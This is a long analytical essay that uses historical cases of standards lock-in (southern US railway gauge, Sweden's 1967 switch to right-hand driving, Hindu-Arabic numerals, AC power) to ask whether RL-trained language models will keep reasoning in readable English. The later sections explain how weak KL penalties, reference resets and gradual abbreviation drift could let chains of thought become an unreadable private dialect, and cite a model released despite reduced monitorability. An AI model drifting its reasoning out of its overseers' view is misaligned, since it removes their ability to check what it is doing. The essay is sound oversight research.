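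Companies rarely know this much about each other. If the first railway believes that the second will follow with probability *p*, it expects to earn 13*p* + 6(1 − *p*) by switching. This exceeds 10 only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. If each railway puts the chance at 50%, neither switches, although both would gain if both did. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. The two railways could solve the problem by announcing their preferences, since they want the same thing. But Farrell and Saloner found that when one company is keen to switch and the other is slightly reluctant, talking can make the inertia worse, because the keen one is less likely to start once it hears of the other's doubts.

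A group can also leave a standard too early. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Farrell and Saloner studied users who arrive after others have committed to a standard. Suppose 100 people own equipment for an old standard and can't change it. The old standard is worth 10 to each user, plus 0.1 for every user it has. Fifty new users arrive, and a new standard is worth 22 to each of them, plus the same 0.1 per user. If they join the old standard, everyone gets 10 + 15 = 25. If they choose the new one, they get 22 + 5 = 27 each, while the old users get only 10 + 10 = 20. The newcomers gain 100 in total and the old users miss out on 500, but the newcomers have no reason to take that loss into account. Farrell and Saloner call this excess momentum.

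Which technology wins can depend on which has a sponsor. In *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (1986), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro defined a sponsor as someone who owns a technology and is therefore willing to invest in promoting it, for instance by selling it below cost at first. Without sponsors, the technology that is better today tends to win, because nobody will pay early users to adopt the other and wait for its benefits. If only one technology has a sponsor, it can win even if it is worse. If both have sponsors, the advantage goes to the one that will be better later, because its owner can expect larger profits and so can offer larger discounts now.

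### The southern railways, 1886

The first American railways served local needs, and each company's chief engineer chose the gauge, the distance between the rails. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) reports that by the early 1880s nearly 70% of southern track had a 5-foot gauge, while about 95% of track in other regions was compatible with a gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches. The disadvantage of the southern gauge was that trains could not cross between the South and other regions. It was no worse in itself, and experts still tend to think that a gauge wider than the modern standard would be better for speed, stability and carrying capacity.

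Railways used gateways at the border, which are converters that let users of two incompatible standards work together. A steam hoist lifted each car off its wheels so that workers could roll a set of the other gauge underneath. Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad* gives a rate of eight to ten cars an hour, so a train of forty cars would have needed at least four hours. The hoists required yards full of spare wheels, and a car on borrowed wheels had to travel slowly because it could tip over on a curve. Some companies laid a third rail instead of using hoists.

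Hardly any company could gain by converting alone. A railway at the edge of the region would only have moved the break in gauge from one end of its line to the other, and one in the interior would have cut itself off from its neighbours. Two lines to the Midwest converted in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors. A cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, coordinated the rest. Most of the region's carriers had joined it to keep prices up. Its railways agreed on the change in July 1885 and, in February 1886, committed themselves to a date.

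Chest of Books' *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 3* describes a rehearsal on 200 miles of line between Rome, Georgia, and Selma, Alabama, about a week before the main change. Men from other divisions came to learn the work. On 31 May and 1 June, crews across the South moved one rail three inches inwards. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was half an inch wider than the national standard, but close enough for the same trains to run on both. The share of southern track compatible with the national standard rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

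Gross estimates that the conversion cost at least $1.2 million, or about $92 a mile. One company spent nearly twice as much per mile, but its total was about 1.6 times what breaks in gauge had directly cost it each year, so it could expect to recover the money in under two years. On the shorter routes Gross studied, the railways' share of freight rose from 40% to 56%, at the expense of steamships. The cartel didn't lower its prices, so the companies that paid for the conversion kept most of the savings.

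Gross thinks the change might not have happened at that time or on that scale without the cartel. That is plausible for the timing, but other regions had already given up three other gauges without this cartel's help, gradually, through conversions and new construction. Central coordination may therefore have affected the speed of the change more than the final result.

### Sweden, 1967

Sweden's Parliament first considered driving on the right in the 1920s. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters chose to stay on the left, but in May 1963 Parliament voted by almost six to one to change anyway. Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* attributes the decision mainly to international traffic. Norway and Finland drove on the right, and officials expected vehicle border crossings to grow from 1.5 million in 1955 to at least 15 million in 1970. Accidents involving foreign cars in Sweden, and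 Swedish cars abroad, were already increasing faster than the crossings.

The change affected 8 million people and 2 million motor vehicles. It cost over 600 million kronor, then about $120 million, and a special vehicle tax paid for nearly all of it. Slightly more than half of the money went to buses, trams and other vehicles, and about 40% to roads and traffic controls. Delay had raised the estimated cost from 16 million kronor for a change in 1943 to 215 million by 1959. Inflation explains part of the increase, but the country also had far more roads, signs and vehicles to convert.

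Sweden couldn't phase in the new rule because all drivers had to switch sides at the same time. The planners also decided against practice beforehand, because in simulations, people who drove on the left, then the right, then the left again made more mistakes than people who had stayed on the left. The equipment was easier to prepare. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, and 1,650 of the 7,700 buses had doors on both sides by the day of the change. Workers painted the new road markings in white alongside the old yellow ones, and drivers were to follow the yellow until 3 September and the white from then on.

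At five that morning the traffic changed sides. The interruption lasted five hours in most of the country and 28 in Stockholm, where it was longest, but habits took longer to change. In a later survey, the average driver had slipped back to the left at least once, and many pedestrians still looked the wrong way before crossing. Traffic deaths did not surge. Popular Science gives 1,077 for 1967, compared with 1,313 in 1965, but the government had also lowered speed limits, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from changing sides.

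Farrell and Saloner's excess inertia only partly describes this case. Most Swedish voters had said they didn't want to switch; they weren't just waiting for one another to do it. Parliament overruled them, partly for the sake of future traffic. Two months after the change, 57% approved and 20% were opposed.

### Roman numerals and the counting board

Unlike rails and road rules, which are ways of moving things around, the Roman numerals used in medieval Europe were part of how people thought through a problem. But people hardly ever calculated with the written numerals, according to Stephen Chrisomalis, an anthropologist who studies number systems. In a podcast interview, *Episode 95* of The Endless Knot, Chrisomalis explains that they did sums on a counting board or with their fingers, then wrote down the result. Chrisomalis therefore rejects the usual explanation that Roman numerals were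 replaced because nobody could do arithmetic with them. A fair comparison is between calculating on a counting board and calculating with a pen.

A counting board has lines for units, tens and hundreds, and the spaces above them are for fives, fifties and five hundreds. The number 27, or XXVII, takes two counters on the tens line, one in the fives space and two on the units line, one for each letter. To multiply it by 34, a person lays out XXVII four times, then three more times one place higher, where the same pattern stands for 270.

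| Counters on the board | 500 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27, four times | | | | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 270, three times | | 6 | 3 | 6 | | |
| All 35 counters | | 6 | 3 | 14 | 4 | 8 |
| After exchanging | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Five counters on a line are worth one in the space above, and two in a space are worth one on the line above. The reckoner makes these exchanges from the bottom up, which leaves ten counters, and records the total as DCCCCXVIII, or 918.

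With the new digits, a clerk writes two partial products and adds them:

$$34\times 7=238,\qquad 34\times 20=680,\qquad 238+680=918$$

The clerk has to know the multiplication table, while someone at the board only has to count. For a small sum like this, the pen may not be faster. But 238 and 680 stay on the page, so a second person can find a mistake in either of them. On the board, the exchanges remove the intermediate steps.

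Raffaele Danna, a historian who has catalogued 1,280 arithmetic texts written between 1202 and 1600, counts this among the new system's main advantages. Danna (2021) adds in *Figuring Out* that the system needed no separate equipment and had a standard way of writing fractions. In a Florentine manual of about 1339, a mark of silver costs 75 soldi in Avignon, where it weighs 8 ounces, but it comes to 8¼ ounces in Genoa. To break even, a merchant selling it in Genoa by the 8-ounce mark must charge 8 × 75 ÷ 8¼, which is 72 soldi and 8 8⁄11 denari. Bankers who profited from tiny differences in exchange rates had to do such calculations constantly, and elevenths of a coin are hard to represent on a counting board laid out in fives and tens.

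These bankers were the first to change. Fibonacci had explained the digits in Latin in 1202, and Tuscan merchants took them up towards the end of that century. Few others followed for a long time. Of the texts in Danna's catalogue, 4 date from the 13th century, 41 from the 14th, 225 from the 15th and 1,009 from the 16th, when printing had made books much cheaper. *Why Learning Numbers Was So Hard in Medieval Europe* (2016) reports a similar delay in other manuscripts, citing research by John Crossley. The new numerals appeared in 7% of those from the 13th century, 17% from the 14th and only 47% from the 15th.

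The main cost was schooling. Written arithmetic required literacy, which merchants had acquired because they ran their businesses by letter. Italian towns developed special schools where children of about 11 to 13 learned the digits and their commercial uses. Florence alone had more than 20. No authority ordered the change, and families, towns and businesses each paid for their own part of it, so nobody kept a total of the cost.

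The knowledge also spread slowly because it depended on people travelling. Most of the early manuals were in Italian dialects and stayed in schools or private collections, so German merchants went to Venice to learn. The trading cities of northern Germany adopted the digits later than those further south. Danna suggests that northern merchants may have distrusted a foreign technique, or that southerners may have kept it to themselves, but has little direct evidence for either. Danna (2026), in *The Craft of Indo-Arabic Numerals*, estimates that the digits took nearly three centuries to become established in northern Europe. In England, Samuel Pepys still needed private lessons in basic arithmetic after joining the Navy Board in the 1660s.

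Another reason for the delay is that people could use both notations. In Florence in the 1380s, tax clerks did rough calculations in the new digits on the back covers and other blank spaces of their registers. Some merchants used the digits for working notes and copied the amounts into the main ledger in Roman numerals. The digits became the main notation in the city's summary records only in the tax survey of 1427. Adam Ries's popular German textbook of 1522 taught calculation both on the counting board and with the pen, and printers were still issuing it in 1656. People thus adopted the new notation first for their working, which only they had to read, and kept the old one for finished documents. A model that reasoned in a dialect and answered in plain English would make the same division between working and finished text.

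Danna and Chrisomalis disagree about how much the better arithmetic mattered. In an interview with Grace East, Chrisomalis says that no one in western Europe seems to have complained in writing about the inefficiency of Roman numerals until the late 17th century, long after most people had stopped using them. Chrisomalis attributes the change to commerce, schooling and literacy, and to what Rosa and Orey (2022), in *Book Review*, describe as frequency dependence, meaning that people pick a notation partly because others already use it. *Reckonings*, a review in *Information & Culture* of Chrisomalis's book of the same name, objects that this explanation largely ignores decades of research on how technologies spread, and that the data are too sparse to settle the matter.

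The absence of complaints is weak evidence that the digits had no practical advantage. Florentine families paid for years of lessons in them, and bankers, who handled the most fractions, adopted them first. But Chrisomalis is right that the advantage was small for anyone who only wanted to add up a bill, and frequency dependence would help explain why such people waited until most people around them had switched.

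Calculating on paper also left a fuller record of the reasoning than the counting board did. A model that switched from words to latent reasoning would leave less of a record.

### Direct current and the rotary converter

Thomas Edison's first central power station opened at Pearl Street in lower Manhattan in 1882, as Knowledge Problem's *Would Thomas Edison Recognize Today’s Grid?* recounts. It supplied direct current, which flows in one direction, at a low voltage. The low voltage limited its reach, because the power lost in a wire is the square of the current times the wire's resistance. Sending 10,000 watts at 100 volts takes 100 amps, and a line with a resistance of 0.1 ohms wastes 1,000 watts. At 1,000 volts the same power takes 10 amps, and the line wastes 10 watts. With alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, companies could use transformers to raise the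 voltage for transmission and lower it at the other end. No comparably cheap method existed for direct current at the time.

By then, however, many cities had cables, motors and trams that ran on direct current. Replacing them all at once would have been very expensive. The rotary converter, a spinning machine that turned alternating current into direct current, made this unnecessary. A company could build a large alternating-current station outside the city, feed the old network through converters, and replace the old parts as they wore out. Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn studied the machine in a 1988 paper. The French version, *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991), examines how the converter helped alternating current spread and drive out direct current in the United States between 1890 and 1910.

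The effect is easy to see in Arthur's model. Suppose a gateway gives each user a fraction *g* of the benefit of the other standard's network. A newcomer then chooses the new standard B over the established standard A when

$$b-a > s\,(1-g)\,(n_A-n_B)$$

where *b* − *a* is B's own advantage and the other symbols are as before. In the earlier example, B needed an advantage of more than 5 to overcome a lead of 50. With a gateway that passes on 80% of the benefit, just over 1 is enough.

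A gateway can also prolong the life of an old standard, since those who stay with it lose less when others leave. The hoists had let southern railways keep their own gauge for years. In New York, the power company Consolidated Edison did not disconnect its last direct-current customer until 2007, 125 years after Pearl Street opened.

Power companies switched from direct to alternating current station by station, without a national decision or a single budget. Manufacturers had a strong interest in persuading them to switch. George Westinghouse's company promoted alternating current from the 1880s, while Edison's fought for direct current. In 1892 Edison's company merged with a rival that made alternating-current equipment to form General Electric, and after that both of the country's largest manufacturers had reason to sell alternating current.

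### Conditions for displacement

Five conditions seem to have helped, though none of the changes met all of them.

| Condition | Southern railways | Sweden | Numerals | Alternating current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain in performance | Yes, but only from matching the neighbours | Modest, and only from matching the neighbours | Yes for long calculations and fractions, little for simple sums | Yes, over long distances |
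| Someone who can move everyone at once | Yes, the cartel | Yes, Parliament | No | No |
| Gateway | Yes, but slow and costly | Slight: buses with two sets of doors | Yes, people and books that used both systems | Yes, the rotary converter |
| New users who outnumber the installed base | No, but the rest of the national network was larger | No | Yes, over several generations of pupils | Yes, as most homes had no electricity in 1890 |
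| Sponsor willing to pay | Yes, the railways themselves | Yes, the state, through a vehicle tax | Only small ones, such as towns and families | Yes, the manufacturers |

In both of the fast changes, a body could set a date for everyone, and there was a way to pay for the work. The new gauge and the new side of the road were no better in themselves than the old ones. When someone can switch the whole group, an improvement too small to attract users one by one can be enough to displace a standard.

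No such authority imposed the other two changes, which depended at first on a large advantage for some users. Bankers gained enough from written fractions to learn the new digits while nearly everyone else kept the counting board, and power companies gained enough from long-distance transmission to buy converters. Many new users then arrived who had never learned or bought the old standard. Most of the old users never had to switch, because the next generation replaced them. This process can overcome a very large installed base, but it took decades for electricity and centuries for numerals.

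Dvorak's keyboard had no large advantage over QWERTY, and nobody could move all typists to it together. Under these conditions, we would expect QWERTY to survive. Its survival is therefore weak evidence about cases where one decision-maker directs all of a standard's users, as a developer directs a model in training.

The table can't show whether these conditions are enough to displace a standard, because it leaves out cases where the same conditions were present and the old standard survived. Historians and economists write about the southern railways and Sweden because the changes were dramatic and they worked, while failed attempts attract less attention. Sweden would have been one of those failures if its story had ended with the 1955 referendum. In 1793, France's revolutionary government decreed a day of ten hours, each with a hundred minutes. It had the authority to move everyone at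 once, and clockmakers provided a gateway by producing dials that showed both systems. But most people went on using the old hours, and the government suspended the new ones in 1795.

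## What lock-in means for a model in training

QWERTY's users were typists, offices and schools, each with its own interests. When a language model reasons in English, it is less obvious who is using the standard. The economic terms apply at three levels, though not equally well. The first is a single training run, which involves one model and one training procedure. The second is a developer's succession of models, each often trained partly on text that an earlier one wrote. The third is the industry, in which many developers share data and tools.

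### Installed base, switching cost and network effect at three levels

Within one training run, the installed base is what the model learned in pretraining. Its parameters make it likely to write English and unlikely to write in a private code, and they also enable it to use the English text in its context. The switching cost is the reward the model loses while it still uses a new code poorly, plus any penalty the developer applies for moving away from the starting model. The closest equivalent to a network effect is that the model must be able to read what it writes. An abbreviation on line 3 of a chain of thought helps only if the model can still interpret it on line 30, just as a typist's training helped only on a matching keyboard.

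A developer's installed base also includes its stock of reasoning examples, its monitoring programs, and staff who read chains of thought to find out what went wrong. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the chain of thought as important to how the company develops its models. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a post comparing the published recipes of models anyone can download, found that nearly all of these models get supervised training on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning. For Qwen3, Alibaba threw out examples that contained incomprehensible text or signs of guessing. Some developers take these examples from their own earlier models, which creates a network effect between generations because readable reasoning in one model makes the next one easier to train.

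Rival companies can also build on each other's work because it is in ordinary language. For *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA began with a small model that DeepSeek had made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA also used a public set of science problems with R1's written solutions, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare R1's answers with the original ones.

| | One training run | A developer's models | The industry |
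|---|---|---|---|
| Installed base | Habits and skills from pretraining | Reasoning examples, monitors, staff who read them | Human text, public datasets, shared tools |
| Switching cost | Reward lost while learning a new code, plus any penalty for leaving the starting model | New examples, new monitors, harder debugging | Every company's costs, plus lost compatibility |
| Network effect | The model must be able to read what it wrote | Each model's reasoning can train the next | Reasoning from one company can train or test another's model |
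| Who can decide to leave | The training procedure, in small steps | The developer | Nobody |

The industry's network effect is weaker than it looks, because it applies mainly to the text that companies exchange. If a company shows customers only the final answer, a private dialect in the reasoning does them no direct harm. Sullivan and Koller also mention gateways that some users have built, which translate "Claudish", the clipped style of Anthropic's Claude models, into plain English. These programs make a dialect easier to live with, so a developer has less reason to prevent one.

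### One optimiser in place of many typists

With QWERTY, typists and offices each depended on what the others used. A training run has no such separate parties. One procedure adjusts all the parameters together, solely to raise the reward. If an abbreviation leads to more right answers, the same update can make the model more likely to write it and better at using it. A run therefore has no counterpart to the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner described, in which each party waits for the others to switch.

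A laboratory can also decide for all its future models, much as Sweden's Parliament decided for all drivers. It may have good reasons to keep reasoning readable, but it doesn't need anyone else's agreement to stop doing so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its own tests had shown a fall in monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning. Only an industry-wide change would require many independent parties to move together.

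However, a single optimiser can still get stuck, because it is short-sighted. It improves the model in small steps, and each step depends on what the model happens to write at the time. In the simplest setting, where the model has a separate score for each way of reasoning, an update raises that score in proportion to

$$p\,(r-\bar r)$$

where *p* is how often the model reasons that way, *r* is how often this succeeds, and *r̄* is the average success rate.

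Suppose a model writes careful English 60% of the time and succeeds in 80% of those attempts. It writes a shorthand 10% of the time, with 85% success, and muddled text the other 30% of the time, with 20% success. Its average success rate is 62.5%. Training reinforces each style by its frequency times its margin over that average, which is 0.6 × 0.175 = 0.105 for English and 0.1 × 0.225 = 0.0225 for the shorthand. Although the shorthand succeeds more often, English's lead grows because the model tries English more often.

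This resembles Arthur's model of lock-in, in which an early lead tends to grow. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, proved that the effect can be severe. They constructed a case where the model starts with at least a one-in-six chance of giving the best response, and ordinary training drives that chance almost to zero while steadily raising the average reward. The model eventually recovers, but the time this takes grows exponentially as the developer demands a result closer to the best possible one.

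*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes a related problem in multi-step reasoning. If a model seldom picks the right step, and wrong steps sometimes lead to a right answer, training can reinforce the wrong steps and leave the model stuck with them.

English could therefore be locked in within a training run through a failure of search, even though nobody has to coordinate. Unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, however, a language model can change its choice. In the example above, once English dominates, the average success rate approaches 80% and English stops gaining. The shorthand can then slowly catch up if the model still uses it occasionally.

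### How strongly a KL penalty holds a model to English

Developers can add a force that deliberately pulls a model back towards its old habits. A KL penalty is a training cost that grows as a model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. With this penalty, training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z)\;-\;\beta\sum_z \pi(z)\ln\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_0(z)}$$

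where *z* is a chain of thought, *r*(*z*) is the average reward it earns, π(*z*) is its probability in the model and π₀(*z*) its probability in the reference model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The number β sets the price of distance.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out which probabilities maximise this quantity, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. The first step is to combine the two sums:

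$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_z \pi(z)\ln\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi^*(z)},\qquad \pi^*(z)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

Here *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities in π\* add up to 1. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same, so the best model is π\*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret this as updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

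The effect on language is easiest to see by comparing two ways of reasoning, English (E) and an alien code (A). Suppose every chain in a given language earns the same average reward. Dividing one probability by the other removes *Z*, and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(E)}=\ln\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(E)}+\frac{r_A-r_E}{\beta}$$

After training, the log-odds of the alien code against English equal the log-odds before training plus the gain in reward divided by β.

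Suppose the log-odds start at −50, so the reference model is about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely to write English as the alien code. Suppose also that accuracy on some kind of problem can't exceed 80% in English but reaches 85% in the alien code, a gain of 0.05. With β = 0.01, the gain adds 0.05/0.01 = 5, so the log-odds rise only to −45 and the model stays with English. With β = 0.0005, the gain adds 100, so the log-odds rise to +50 and the model almost always writes the alien code. The two are equally likely at β = 0.001.

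This condition has the same form as the one for a new rival in Arthur's model. The alien code wins only if its advantage exceeds β times English's lead of 50, where β takes the place of the value that each earlier adopter adds. But a developer chooses β before training and can change it at any time, while no one could choose how much typists gained from each other's presence.

If both languages earn the same reward, the last term is zero and the old proportions remain. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that this holds in general for outputs with equal rewards. Even a tiny penalty therefore favours English over an alien code that brings no benefit. Without the penalty (β = 0), the objective does not favour English. Any gain, however small, then makes the alien code the best choice, and if there is no gain, every mixture of the two is equally good.

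Penalties this weak are common in practice. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training reasoning models, leaves out the KL term because such models move far from their starting point anyway. NVIDIA set β to 0.0001 in *Scaling Up RL*. At that value, a gain of half a percentage point would cancel a log-odds of −50. This estimate is rough because NVIDIA's procedure also rescales the rewards, but a penalty this small could hardly keep a model using English if it had a useful alternative.

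### Why a model can't jump to a private language but may drift into one

The formula describes where training would end if it could find the best possible model. In practice, a model learns only from its own attempts. If the probability of a code appearing in any one attempt is e⁻⁵⁰, the chance that it appears even once in a billion attempts is about one in five trillion. The model would therefore keep reasoning in English in this case, even with no KL penalty.

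*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same barrier for correct solutions. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, but many correct solutions are so unlikely that no realistic number of attempts will produce one. To test whether reinforcement learning overcomes this, Wu, Xuan and colleagues compared six models trained with it, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to their earlier versions, allowing roughly 1,000 to 16,000 attempts per problem. For each trained model, at most 2% of the problems it solved were ones its earlier version had never solved.

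Reinforcement learning had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. On some hard graph-colouring puzzles, success on a single attempt rose from 12% to 96%, but the model could solve every puzzle within 2,048 attempts both before and after training. A smaller model gained more. 10% of the problems it solved were ones it had not solved before training, although Wu and colleagues allowed only 256 attempts in that comparison. These results suggest that training rarely finds something the model almost never writes, though they concern which problems a model can solve, not how it words its reasoning.

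The usual KL penalty can strengthen the barrier. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the penalty discourages a model from exploring reasoning that the reference model rarely produces, and proposes a different form that allows more exploration.

But a model can reach an alien code gradually. Suppose the code differs from English in fifty small ways, such as leaving out "the", writing "w/" for "with", or using one word for a step that normally takes a sentence. Suppose also that the odds of each change against the ordinary wording are e⁻¹, or about 0.37 to 1, so the model already makes each change 27% of the time. If the changes are independent, the odds of a text with all fifty against a text with none are e⁻⁵⁰, the same as before. Yet each change appears in about a quarter of the attempts, so if each one increases the reward,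 training can reinforce all fifty from the start.

Gradual drift avoids the exploration barrier but not the KL penalty. If the fifty changes contribute equally to the total gain of 0.05, each adds 0.001. With β = 0.01, the log-odds of each change rise only from −1 to −0.9, and the model makes the change 29% of the time. With β = 0.0005, they rise to +1, and the model makes the change 73% of the time. Over all fifty changes, the log-odds sum to −45 and +50, the same totals as for the single jump.

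Such small gains are also hard to detect. If about 80% of attempts succeed, it takes roughly 3 million attempts to distinguish a gain of 0.001 from luck. With NVIDIA's settings of 256 problems per round and 16 attempts at each, training would take about 800 rounds to produce that many. Testing fifty changes does not take fifty times as long, because every attempt contains a mixture of them and so tests them all at once.

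The argument for drift depends on each change being useful by itself, but some improvements work only as a complete system. A medieval clerk who wrote 5 instead of V but otherwise kept Roman numerals would have gained nothing, because the new digits helped with calculation only when their value depended on their position. If better codes for reasoning are like this, the first steps towards them bring no benefit, and English is a local optimum, as Arike's sweet-spot argument claims. If they are more like abbreviations, which are useful individually, a model can adopt them one at a time.

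### What happens when developers reset the reference model

A KL penalty limits how far a model in training can move from a reference model, so the limit on its total drift depends on whether the reference stays fixed. NVIDIA found that as training continued, the penalty could dominate the training objective and slow further learning. When scores fell or stopped improving, its researchers replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. This reset the penalty to zero, so the model was no longer penalized for its earlier drift.

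Huang and colleagues give the formula for repeated resets. If training fully solves each stage, then after *t* stages

$$\pi_t(z)\;\propto\;\pi_0(z)\,e^{\,t\,r(z)/\beta}$$

In the earlier example with β = 0.01, each stage adds 5 to the log-odds of the alien code. They rise from −50 to −45 after one stage, to zero after ten, and to +50 after twenty. Twenty stages with this stronger penalty therefore produce the same log-odds as a single stage with β = 0.0005. The difficulty of exploration need not prevent this if the code consists of fifty small changes, because each change becomes slightly more common at every stage.

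Huang and colleagues recommend resets because, with a strong penalty and frequent resets, the model moves a short way at a time and is less likely to lose its best responses, which it lost in their example of ordinary training. The same method also removes any fixed limit on how far the model can eventually move from English.

Training each new model on the previous one's chains of thought can have a similar effect, because each model starts with the drift of the one before. A filter like the one for Qwen3 works against this as long as it tests whether people can understand the text, because that standard doesn't change as the model does. A filter that used the latest model to judge readability would be less reliable, since that model might rate its own dialect as clear.

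### Whether reinforcement learning is strong enough to leave English

There are two opposing explanations for why today's chains of thought are still mostly readable. One is that reinforcement learning is too weak to move a model far from what it learned in pretraining. The other is that reinforcement learning hasn't gone on long enough. On this view, nothing in the reward favours English, so a strong enough optimiser would eventually train the model out of using it.

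The best evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model only weakly comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised training with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. Both methods reached similar scores on the new task, but the models kept nearly all their other skills with reinforcement learning and forgot much more with supervised training.

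The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, and reinforcement learning had produced a smaller divergence. To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. Two used the model's own attempts and two used examples from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own attempts kept it closer to the original, while learning from wrong answers made little difference.

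They also proved, in a simplified setting, that when rewards are only 0 or 1, this kind of training arrives at the model closest to the original among all those that always answer correctly. They call this principle RL's Razor. The trained model drops the original's failed attempts and keeps the successful ones in the same proportions to one another.

Suppose a model writes English in 99% of its attempts and a shorthand in 1%, and succeeds 80% of the time in English and 85% in the shorthand. Once training has removed the failures, the shorthand's share has risen only from 1% to 1.06%. In the KL example, English could never do better than 80%, so moving away from English always brought a gain. Here the model learns to write only the English chains that work, and once its English attempts always succeed, the shorthand has no advantage.

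If English succeeds only 1% of the time and the shorthand 50%, however, removing the failures raises the shorthand's share from 1% to 34%. RL's Razor therefore favours English on problems that people know how to reason through, but protects it much less on problems where ordinary reasoning nearly always fails.

RL's Razor is compatible with Sullivan and Koller's proof that supervised training limits language drift while outcome rewards don't, because the two measure distance from different points. RL's Razor measures it from the original model, and Sullivan and Koller measure it from human language. Supervised training moves a model towards its examples, so if they are human-like, the model ends up near human language even if it moves a long way. Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to where it started, but sets no fixed limit on how far it can drift.

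Some researchers have looked for the same conservatism in the parameters. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning changed as few as 5% of a model's parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to rounding, because the usual number format is too coarse to record very small updates. When they repeated the training in a finer format, performance was identical but the changes were no longer confined to a few parameters. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that five runs with different data changed the same regions of one model, which suggests that pretraining steers later updates. Neither result is strong evidence about wording. In a small image-recognition experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, the size of the parameter changes explained at most 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for the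 KL divergence in outputs.

Another argument that reinforcement learning puts only weak pressure on a model's language is that it provides very little information. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a popular training library, gives a figure of about one bit per attempt, whereas in pretraining a model learns from every word. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) counters that this bit is exactly about success at the task, while most of what a model learns in pretraining is not. The numbers also support this reply, since raising the log-odds of an existing code by 50 takes about 72 bits and a large run makes millions of attempts. Each attempt carries much less than a bit about any particular wording, and inventing a new code would require far more information than choosing between existing ones. Even so, a large run probably provides too much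 information for this limit alone to keep a model in English.

The main weakness of RL's Razor as evidence for lock-in is the size of the models it tested. The largest had 7 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for frontier models. Their theorem also compares models that answer everything correctly, and training on difficult problems may never produce such a model. While a model still makes mistakes, an unusual wording can improve its score.

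The warning from Korbak and colleagues about scaling up outcome-based training therefore still applies. Chains of thought may be readable today because reinforcement learning is too weak to change them, or because English is about as good as any nearby alternative. How the wording changes with further training would distinguish the two explanations. Reasoning should become stranger under the first, especially on problems where unusual wording helps, and stay mostly unchanged under the second.

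## DeepSeek's models: mixed languages, English defaults and shorthand

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, along with an unusually full account of how it had trained them. It trained one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with outcome-based reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without first giving it examples of good reasoning to copy. The model is one of the clearest examples among large models of how this kind of training affects reasoning when the developer does nothing to keep it readable.

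### R1-Zero under outcome-based training

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual supervised stage because, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags.

For each question the model made 16 attempts, and the training procedure compared each attempt's reward *r* with those of the whole group:

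$$A=\frac{r-\text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training reinforces any Chinese phrase or odd abbreviation in a correct attempt as much as the rest of that attempt.

Each step used 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. In the supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers explain that a model can move far from its original reference over thousands of steps, and that the resets balance exploration against stability. This setup only weakly constrained the model to stay close to its starting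 point. In the earlier KL example, a coefficient of 0.001 was just low enough for an alien code to match English, even without resets.

During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought became much longer, and it checked its own work more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent only after step 8,000.

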